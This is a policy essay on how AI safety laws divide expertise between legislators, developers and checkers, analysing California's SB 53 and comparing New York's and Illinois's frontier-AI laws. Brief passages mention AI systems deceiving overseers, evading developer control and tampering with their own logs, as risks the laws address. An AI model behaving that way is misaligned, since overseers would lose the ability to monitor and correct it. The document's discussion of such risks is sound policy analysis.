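# Outcome-based and disclosure-based AI rules as substitutes for builder expertise

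## The claim that only developers know enough, and four kinds of rule

Governments that regulate dangerous industries, such as offshore drilling or chemical manufacturing, have to decide how much of the engineering to write into law. A rule can require a specific technical measure, require a result and let the company choose how to achieve it, or require the company to publish what it does. Some recent laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, avoid prescribing technical measures. The leading example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which specifies what developers must publish and report about catastrophic risk but leaves the technical method to them.

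One reason for this design is the expertise gap, the difference between what developers know about their models and what lawmakers, regulators and the public know. People who train and run frontier models gain builder expertise, such as knowledge of which safeguards users get around and how a model behaves before developers add any. They publish only part of what they learn. If credible safety rules need builder expertise, a legislature cannot write them by itself. A law that leaves the method open may avoid this problem, depending on who has to know what after it takes effect.

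### The claim and a reply

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made this claim bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* quotes him as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". He preferred to have the existing companies define reasonable boundaries. Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023) reports that he thought premature regulation always turns out restrictive, and that he wanted the key players to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. But he also wanted guardrails on the worst behaviours, and international agreement on what those were. Schmidt had government experience himself, as chair of the National Security Commission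 on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the United States in 2021 to put $40 billion into the technology.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more about their systems than officials do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) assumes that firms in regulated industries generally can work out how to reach a given social result more easily than the government usually can. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premises that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that frontier developers are best placed to devise new safety practices.

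The dispute is over whether developers should set the limits because they know more. That conclusion also depends on developers having the right motives, which the scholars who accept that developers know more do not take for granted. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies have no built-in reason to bear the cost of protecting the public, or to reveal what they know about how their conduct affects it. Schuett and colleagues likewise assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Schmidt himself later put the point more softly. Fortune (2024) quoted him in December of that year as saying that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions", a view he linked to his late co-author Henry Kissinger. He added that government has a role, but this leaves open where government would get the knowledge it needs.

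Developers' own statements tend to be milder than Schmidt's of 2023. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that the law require developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", similar to its own safety policy and those that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had. A legal duty to publish would standardise the industry's best practices "without setting them in stone", and would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a fuller set of obligations, including tests for a defined list of catastrophic risks. It called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI young, and said it was more confident in some of its proposals than in others. Anthropic does not ask government to stay out in either document, but a law that starts from what the leading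 companies already do gives builder expertise a large influence on its content, even where officials write the final text.

Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thinks outsiders can take part in governing AI. In *How to Govern AI*, Toner (2024) advised a lay audience not to be intimidated by the technology or by the people and companies building it. She said technologists sometimes act as though nobody is entitled to an opinion without being "elbows deep in the technical details".

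More relevant to Schmidt's argument, Toner also said that experts know plenty about how to build and run AI systems but much less about how the systems work inside, where there are up to trillions of numbers and no good method yet for working out what each one does. If that is right, developers also lack some of the knowledge that outside rule-writers lack, and building a model does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do. Developers who cannot explain a model still know more about it than an official who has only read about it, because they have tested it and watched it fail.

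### Four kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply: planning, acting or output.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation, applies at the acting stage and specifies the technical measure the company must take. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 study of pipeline and offshore oil and gas regulation, gives examples such as requiring a company to install a particular type of valve or build a pipeline from a specified grade of steel.

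An outcome rule, or performance standard, applies at the output stage. It specifies a result to reach or avoid but not the method. Examples include a limit on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions and a requirement that everyone in a building be able to get out within a set time.

A management-based rule applies at the planning stage. The company must assess its own risks, write a plan to manage them and, in most versions, follow it. Coglianese and Lazer describe the food-safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant has to identify where hazards could enter its production, pick the points at which it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor those limits, correct any breach and keep records. The government publishes guides with examples, but the plant chooses the limits and the technology. The plant does not need advance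 approval for its plan, though inspectors can later find the plan inadequate. Massachusetts, by contrast, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry the plans out.

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report information, for example on product labels or in figures for toxic emissions. It doesn't belong to any one stage because its purpose can vary. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as the goal of a rule when the aim is to inform the public. A regulator can pursue that goal by dictating the exact label or by requiring only that readers end up informed. When the aim is to make managers notice and reduce the harm they have to report, Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as an elementary management-based rule. The study's second chapter, the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, takes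 much the same view. For AI, it makes sense to treat disclosure as a separate kind of rule because several recent state laws require companies to publicly describe their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes.

The National Academies study also distinguishes narrow rules, which target one contributor to a harm, from broad rules, which target the harm as a whole. The three stages do not capture this distinction, and outcome rules can be either narrow or broad. A shock-resistance test for an electrical part is narrow, and an inspector can run it. American employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards and oil companies' liability for spills are broad, and both mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. The study gives several reasons why that may be too late: managers may believe the accident will not happen, bankruptcy and insurance limit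 what the company can lose, and penalties after the fact may be unacceptable as the only control on a catastrophe.

Regulators and companies often describe management-based rules as "performance-based" because both kinds leave the company free to choose its technology. The National Academies consider this a mistake. Management-based rules require an activity, such as running a safety programme, and a company can run the programme faithfully and still have the accident it was meant to prevent. The same mistake is easy to make with AI rules. A law that requires a developer to write and publish a safety framework leaves the technical method open, but it does not require any particular result.

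Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that suits a problem depends on two conditions. An outcome rule can work if the government can cheaply measure the harmful output, or something that tracks it closely. Carbon dioxide is their easy case, since a regulator can calculate emissions from the inputs without a detector on the chimney. A prescriptive rule can work if companies in a sector operate in similar ways and their technology stays stable, because one good method will suit nearly all of them. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

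Frontier AI seems to fall mostly into that last group. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Coglianese argues that regulators will almost never have the capacity to tell firms how to design and train their algorithms. He thinks outcome rules are difficult too, because results such as "safe" are hard to define in measurable terms. Much of his argument depends on the variety of AI, from cancer screening to autopilots. Variety matters less for a law covering a handful of companies that build similar models, where the speed of change is the bigger obstacle to requiring a fixed method.

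Real laws combine these kinds of rule. All five safety regulators in the National Academies' study required management programmes and also enforced narrower rules. The American offshore and pipeline regulators added the programmes to a larger body of specific requirements, while Britain and Norway put them at the centre of their offshore regimes. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses and requires a continuous risk-management process for other high-risk ones. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for AI but still see room for a specific command where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line information to a user who asks how to harm themselves. It is therefore more useful to analyse each duty separately, since one statute may contain a dozen, each with its own demands on the people who write, obey and check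 it.

### One problem under all four

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own machines without the developer's monitoring and has a good chance of stripping out its safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, including preventing the theft of its models, among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically".

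A prescriptive rule might require developers to encrypt stored model weights, limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, and have two employees approve any copy. To write such a rule well, a legislature or agency has to know how developers store and use weights, how a thief might try to steal them, which measures would prevent that, and how much each measure would slow ordinary research. It also has to guess how long those answers will stay true. Checking compliance is easier, because an inspector can compare the installation with the rule. Confirming that the encryption works as described takes some skill, but the inspector does not have to decide whether encryption was the right requirement.

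An outcome rule can be short. A broad version would penalise any developer whose weights are stolen. But copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know of a theft, and a year with no known theft is weak evidence of good security. A narrower version would require the weights to withstand a test attack by a team with a stated level of skill, money and time. Somebody has to choose that level, which depends on whether the weights must be safe from a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. A government's own security agencies may well know more than any developer about resisting an intelligence service. Somebody also has to stage the attack. A weak test team will pass a weak system, so the checker needs people about as good as the attackers the rule is meant to guard against.

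A management-based rule would require the developer to list the ways its weights could leak, rank them, choose defences, write the plan down, follow it and revise it. The rule-writer needs to know what a sound planning process contains, and can borrow much of that from other industries. The checker has the harder job of judging whether a plausible plan is good and whether the developer is following it.

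A disclosure rule would require the developer to publish an account of how it protects its weights, or to report thefts to the state. The rule-writer must know which facts would let an outsider judge the protection, and the reader must be able to tell whether the account is true and what it implies. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure works only if agencies have the technical expertise to identify the relevant information and verify it. An account of security measures that is detailed enough to convince an expert may also help someone steal the weights.

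| Kind of rule | Rule-writer must know | Developer must know | Checker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: encrypt weights, two people approve each copy | Which measures stop theft, what they cost in lost work, when they will go out of date | How to install and run the named measures | Whether the named measures are present and working |
| Outcome: weights withstand a test attack of stated strength | Which attackers matter and how much resistance is enough | How to reach that level of resistance | How to stage a realistic attack and interpret the result |
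| Management-based: write, follow and revise a security plan | What a sound planning process contains | Its own weak points and which defences suit them | Whether the plan is good enough for this company, and whether staff follow it |
| Disclosure: publish how the company protects its weights | Which facts would let an outsider judge the protection | What it does, and what it can reveal safely | Whether the account is true and complete, and how much safety it implies |

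Leaving the method open moves the need for expertise from writing the rule to checking compliance. The developer also needs more knowledge but, on Schmidt's own argument, already has it, while the checker may not.

Older industries have already made this change. When Britain and Norway built their offshore regimes around management plans, the regulators concluded that they needed different staff. According to a National Academies study, they gradually replaced inspectors who worked from checklists with engineers and other specialists who could review an operator's plan, suggest improvements and spot gaps in how it was carried out. Elected officials gave them the money and freedom to do this. The study is evidence only about staffing, because it did not assess whether the North Sea approach prevents more accidents than the American one.

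When inspectors lack expertise, enforcing a management-based rule can be reduced to checking whether a document contains the right headings. The US federal pipeline safety agency relies on state inspectors to enforce its management-based rule for local gas distribution. It gives them an 11-page form with about 50 questions, most of them yes-or-no, which largely concern whether the operator's written plan contains the required elements. For its own auditors of long-distance gas pipelines, the agency wrote a 132-page manual, in which it tells them to read records, interview staff and judge whether the operator's risk assessment has kept up with new information. Some of the difference is due to the distribution rules being simpler, but the National Academies also attribute it to the agency's recognition that not every state could carry out the longer audit.

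The move still has some benefit. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, which seems plausible. Someone reviewing a weight-security plan considers one company's arrangements and can question the people who run them, whereas someone writing a prescriptive rule has to foresee every company's arrangements for years ahead. But an agency writes a rule only once, while it has to check each company's compliance repeatedly, and the checks require access to material that developers would rather keep private. Schuett and colleagues accept this drawback. They recommend starting with broad principles, but only together with close oversight by regulators and third parties and an urgent effort to build regulatory capacity. They expect the rules to become more specific as knowledge improves.

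### Three judgments

Under any kind of safety rule, someone must choose the standard, measure the developer against it, and decide whether the developer has met it. For model weights, someone picks the attacker that the defences must stop, someone runs the test attack or examines the plan, and someone rules on the result. That result may well be ambiguous. The testers might reach the right server but copy only a fraction of the weights, or get in only after the company lends them an employee's password. Deciding whether that counts as a pass is a separate judgment from establishing what happened in the test.

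Builder expertise matters most in measuring, where a tester who has never worked with a frontier developer's systems may not know where to look. It also helps in choosing the standard, since a legislature should know what a given level of security would cost. But that choice also depends on how much risk the public should bear, and training models gives nobody special authority on that question. Deciding whether a developer has met the standard requires enough technical skill to read the evidence and some independence from the company, which has a financial stake in the answer. In his 2023 remark, Schmidt treated the three tasks as one thing that government could not get right.

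An assessment of any mechanism in an AI law, whether a published framework, an incident report or an outside audit, should identify who makes each of these judgments in practice. The text of the statute may not make this clear. A law can name a state agency as its enforcer and still leave the developer to choose the attacker, run the test and interpret the result, if the agency employs nobody who could dispute the developer's conclusions.

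## What California's SB 53 requires and what it leaves to developers

California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to write down, publish and follow their own arrangements for limiting catastrophic risk. To help enforce the law, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

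The legislature chose those harms and numbers but left companies almost every decision about how to prevent the harms. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the earlier bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards, issued guidance and updated the list of covered models.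 The Attorney General could have asked for unredacted safety records.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the part of his veto message that the committee reprints, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and said that safety protocols must be adopted. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any solution to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

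SB 53 does little to address the complaint about size, because it still selects models by the computing power used to train them and adds a revenue test that limits the strictest duties to the companies with the highest revenue. But it requires much less of those companies, and it addresses the demand for evidence by requiring them to produce some.

That approach came from a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which describes its principles as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

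The Assembly committee quotes the report's reasoning. The group accepted Schmidt's premise that developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks but, unlike him, concluded that policymakers and outside experts should get access to that information, because companies cannot always be relied on to volunteer it. Its example was the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, and addressed independent evaluation. On internal use, it warned that a sufficiently capable system might learn to deceive its overseers, so oversight had to begin before a product went on sale.

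Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on the report. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced amendments that would make the bill a "first-in-the-nation transparency requirement" for the largest AI companies.

By September the bill had become narrower. The committee lists the changes since its own earlier vote of 10 to 0, and says their purpose was to address opponents' concerns. Several of them removed a check from outside the company:

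- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead send the Legislature recommendations each year.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. They would send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries.
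- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

Other amendments narrowed the law and reduced its penalties. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. They made some kinds of incident reportable only if they caused actual harm. They also added a good-faith exception to the ban on false statements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

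The amendments were printed about a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The committee's list of supporters included Anthropic and labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still opposed, and three other business associations opposed the bill unless it was amended further. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, linked the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

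The bill became law on 29 September 2025. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's systems and that Wiener called this a mistake.

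### A framework covering ten matters

The central duty is in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must apply to the company's frontier models and describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, which are, in slightly shortened form:

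1. building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework
2. defining and assessing the capability thresholds that the company uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations, meaning measures to reduce the risk, on the basis of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
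5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

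The law asks for a document that "describes how" the company "approaches" each item on the list. The company must describe its thresholds under item 2 and its mitigations under item 3, but the law specifies neither. Under item 5, it must describe its policy on third parties, but the law does not specify which tests outsiders should run or how much access they should have. The Assembly committee wrote in its summary that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risk.

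Suppose two developers write frameworks that cover biological weapons. The first sets its threshold at the point where a model helps people with an undergraduate biology degree complete most steps of a laboratory test task. Above that threshold, it promises to filter the model's answers and to pay an outside laboratory to attack the filters before release. The second treats a model as dangerous when its safety committee concludes that the model adds substantially to what experts can already do. It then applies whatever safeguards the committee thinks proportionate and consults outsiders where useful. The first framework is far more informative and probably more cautious, but both seem to satisfy items 2, 3 and 5 because each describes a threshold, a set of mitigations and a policy on third parties.

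The law may set a minimum for what a framework must contain. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a general statement of intentions might not qualify. Item 2 also refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, which suggests that the developer must have some. A company that declared it had none would be relying on a broad reading of the committee's phrase "whether and how". The Attorney General could plausibly argue that a document without thresholds was not a framework. Arguing that a threshold was too high would be much harder, because the law contains no standard for a court to compare it with.

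Item 1 is the only one that refers the developer to standards from outside the company, and it could become more important as standards bodies publish more about frontier AI. For now, the law does not specify which standards count, and it requires the company only to describe how it approaches incorporating them. "Industry-consensus best practices" are also largely what builders have learned and agreed on, so the outside standard may still come from within the industry.

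Item 7 deals with the theft of model weights but does not specify which attackers the defences must stop. It covers only unreleased weights, since anyone can already download published ones.

This drafting let the legislature avoid several questions that require builder expertise, such as which test best detects dangerous biological knowledge or which safeguard users find easiest to get around. The legislature took the headings from developers' existing frameworks and made them compulsory. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already established frontier AI frameworks voluntarily as "an industry best practice". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

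SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, which adds a management-based rule to the duty to publish. A developer that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law. But no official has express power to reject the framework because its safeguards are too weak, as inspectors of meat and poultry plants can do with a plant's plan.

Developers can also change their frameworks without approval, even if the change raises a threshold or drops a safeguard. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

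### Reports, false statements and redactions

Unlike the framework, which covers a company's models in general, the transparency report covers one model. The developer must publish the report by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version of it.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must disclose its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These disclosures don't require the developer to assess the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They can put all of this in a system card, the document that leading companies already publish with a new model.

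The report describes the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so how informative it is depends on how demanding the framework is. The Assembly committee noted that existing model cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but does not require it. A company may publish the report on the day it releases the model, so the state gets no time to study it before release.

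A developer may use a model internally for months before release, to write code or run experiments, and the model could do harm during that time if it evaded control. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" they make of the risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule". The developer does not need the office's agreement. If the office thought a yearly schedule unreasonable, the likely remedy would be a lawsuit by the Attorney General.

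The word "any" also gives developers discretion, because the law sets no minimum number of internal assessments and no method for them. The number of summaries and what they cover will depend on what the developer promised under item 10 of its framework. The office must keep the summaries secure and limit access to staff who need to know. It must review incident reports from developers, but the law does not require it to review these summaries.

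Section 22757.12 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. This is the only standard in the section that a company cannot write for itself. A developer may choose a weak safeguard but may not falsely claim that it is in place.

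SB 53's ban on false statements exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice with a biological weapon, and an outside group later gets such help from it with a better method of questioning. The developer's statement was false, but it may still have been reasonable if the company used the best testing methods known at the time. A court would probably need expert witnesses to establish what those methods were, and many of the people qualified to testify will have worked for frontier developers.

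Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concerns behind it allow, and keep the full version for five years. The developer first decides what is necessary. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of safety records. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, although the five-year rule preserves the evidence in case investigators obtain it by other legal means.

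### Employees who report problems

Whistleblowers could give the state some builder expertise without the company filtering it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The law does not list journalists as recipients of protected reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency chapter or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

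Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. In a retaliation case, once the employee shows that reporting contributed to their treatment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections are fairly strong for the employees they cover.

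SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a member of the safety team, but may exclude an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices that a model has been tampering with its own logs. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics sought.

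"Illusion" is somewhat too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees SB 53 doesn't cover when they disclose violations. That law helps less, however, because SB 53 requires so little. If a company's framework permits a dangerous practice, the practice may not violate any law, and only covered employees have SB 53's separate protection for reporting the danger itself.

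### Who makes the three judgments

The table shows who makes the three judgments under each duty, including the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in the next section of the code. If the Attorney General sues, a court makes the final decision, so the last column shows who decides before then.

| Duty in SB 53 | Kind of rule | Who chooses the standard | Who measures | Who decides, short of a lawsuit |
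|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on ten matters | Disclosure | Legislature chooses the headings, developer the content | Any reader can check for the headings | Developer |
| Implement and follow the framework | Management-based | Developer | Developer, through its own governance | Developer |
| Review the framework yearly, publish and justify changes | Management-based and disclosure | Legislature sets the timetable, developer the changes | Developer | Developer |
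| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Disclosure | Legislature lists the items, large developers choose the risk assessments | Developer, with outside evaluators if it uses them | Developer |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Disclosure | Developer chooses the assessments and may set another reasonable schedule | Developer | Developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | Disclosure | Legislature | Whoever can get the evidence, including employees | Attorney General, when deciding whether to sue |
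| Redact only what is necessary | Disclosure | Legislature lists the permitted grounds | Developer | Developer |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure | Legislature | Developer, though the public can also report | Developer at first, then the Office of Emergency Services on review |
| Do not silence or punish covered employees | Support for disclosure | Legislature | The employee and the company, with evidence | Company, unless the employee goes to court |

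The legislature set standards mainly for matters that require no knowledge of AI, such as deadlines, honesty and retaliation, which legislators understand at least as well as developers do. Developers usually choose the technical standards themselves and then judge whether they have met them.

No row contains a required safety outcome. A developer could publish a framework, follow it, report truthfully and still release a model that helps someone kill thousands of people, without violating SB 53. Other laws might still make the developer liable, since SB 53's duties add to existing ones. A developer can also set something like an outcome rule for itself, for example by promising in its framework never to release a model above a certain threshold without a safeguard that passes a stated test. That promise would bind the developer until it changed the framework. The legislature acknowledged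 the limits of its approach in the law's findings, saying it intended to create more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### The case for gathering evidence first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design most fully in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 and similar laws into practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. It leaves companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims.

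On this view, the law deliberately sets no required threshold. If nobody yet knows where the threshold for biological risk should be, requiring several companies to publish theirs and explain each change gives a future legislature thresholds to compare. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

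The argument is a strong reason to begin with disclosure, but it describes SB 53 less well, because the law relies much more on trust than on verification. ARI points out that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text largely supports this. Officials can read what developers send, and the Attorney General can go to court, but the law sets up no inspections or audits. Companies also select the evidence they disclose and nobody checks it, so it may mislead the legislature that later relies on it.

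Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as something to be decided during implementation, though the statute gives the state few ways to require more.

There is some overlap between the people who designed the policy, those who assess it and those who build the technology. Scott Singer, the lead writer at Carnegie, was also a lead author of the California Report. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and helped write the Carnegie report, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. Another of its authors, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Chen's hiring is a small sign that the office can recruit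 people who understand frontier AI, though the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI show that it has to compete for them with the companies whose reports it receives.

### What New York and Illinois leave less open

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among American states that developers should be required to publish and implement safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that copy much of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its list of ten matters. The differences show which gaps in SB 53 later legislators thought they could close.

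New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each of the ten matters. This small change from California's wording has some practical use, because the imaginary company that left everything to its safety committee might satisfy California's law but would struggle to call its framework detailed. "Handles" also suggests an account of what the company does, while California's "approaches" could mean little more than a general attitude. The Act still does not specify what the threshold or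 the mitigation should be.

New York also has more control over how information is reported and shared. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may pass those summaries to other government bodies, which SB 53 does not expressly provide for. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that period can start when they reasonably believe one has occurred.

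New York funds the office by charging large developers a share of its costs, and these developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, so the office needs no technical skill to check most of it. The funding matters more because it could pay for people who can judge a framework. The Act's section on rulemaking authority may also let the regulator ask for more without a new statute. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the Legislature. Its yearly review concerns which models and companies the law covers, and it has no mandate to review what a framework should contain.

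New York's RAISE Act is weaker than California's SB 53 in one respect. The final Act has neither whistleblower protections nor the third-party audits that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York officials will therefore depend more on what companies choose to send them.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the law's main advance on the other two states. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, but doubt that a profession able to do the audits exists yet.

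Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps SB 53's phrase "describes how the large frontier developer approaches". Its framework requirement and audits begin in January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

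The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess in detail the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

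Illinois therefore gives part of the measuring to an outside auditor. A company that promised outside testing and skipped it would have to hide the omission from an auditor entitled to see its records. But the audit checks compliance with the law's framework and reporting duties, and the developer still writes its own framework. If a company set its threshold for biological risk so high that no model would ever reach it, an auditor could still find that the company had followed its framework, because the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

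## What published safety frameworks tell an outside reader

A published safety framework improves safety only once somebody uses it. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a book on mostly American transparency policies, Fung, Graham and Weil describe the steps such policies depend on: a company publishes information, readers change their behavior in response, and the company notices and changes its own conduct. They conclude that this works best when the information fits into decisions people already make.

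For a frontier model, much of the process of using disclosure to change a developer's behavior requires builder expertise. Suppose a developer reports that its new model did badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge. A reader must be able to tell whether the test was hard enough and whether the testers pushed the model as a determined criminal would. That reader then needs a way to act, such as cancelling a contract, holding a hearing or suing. Finally, the developer must have more to lose by ignoring the reader than by improving. Builder expertise matters most for reading the report, though a critic also needs some to know what change to ask for.

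Safety disclosures are harder to act on for AI than for many products. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a bad hygiene grade avoids food poisoning, but a business that drops a chatbot because it distrusts the developer's biological safeguards is still as exposed to an attack by one of the developer's other customers. Buyers therefore have little selfish reason to respond to what they learn from a framework about catastrophic risk, so responding falls mainly to governments, journalists, investors and the developer's own staff.

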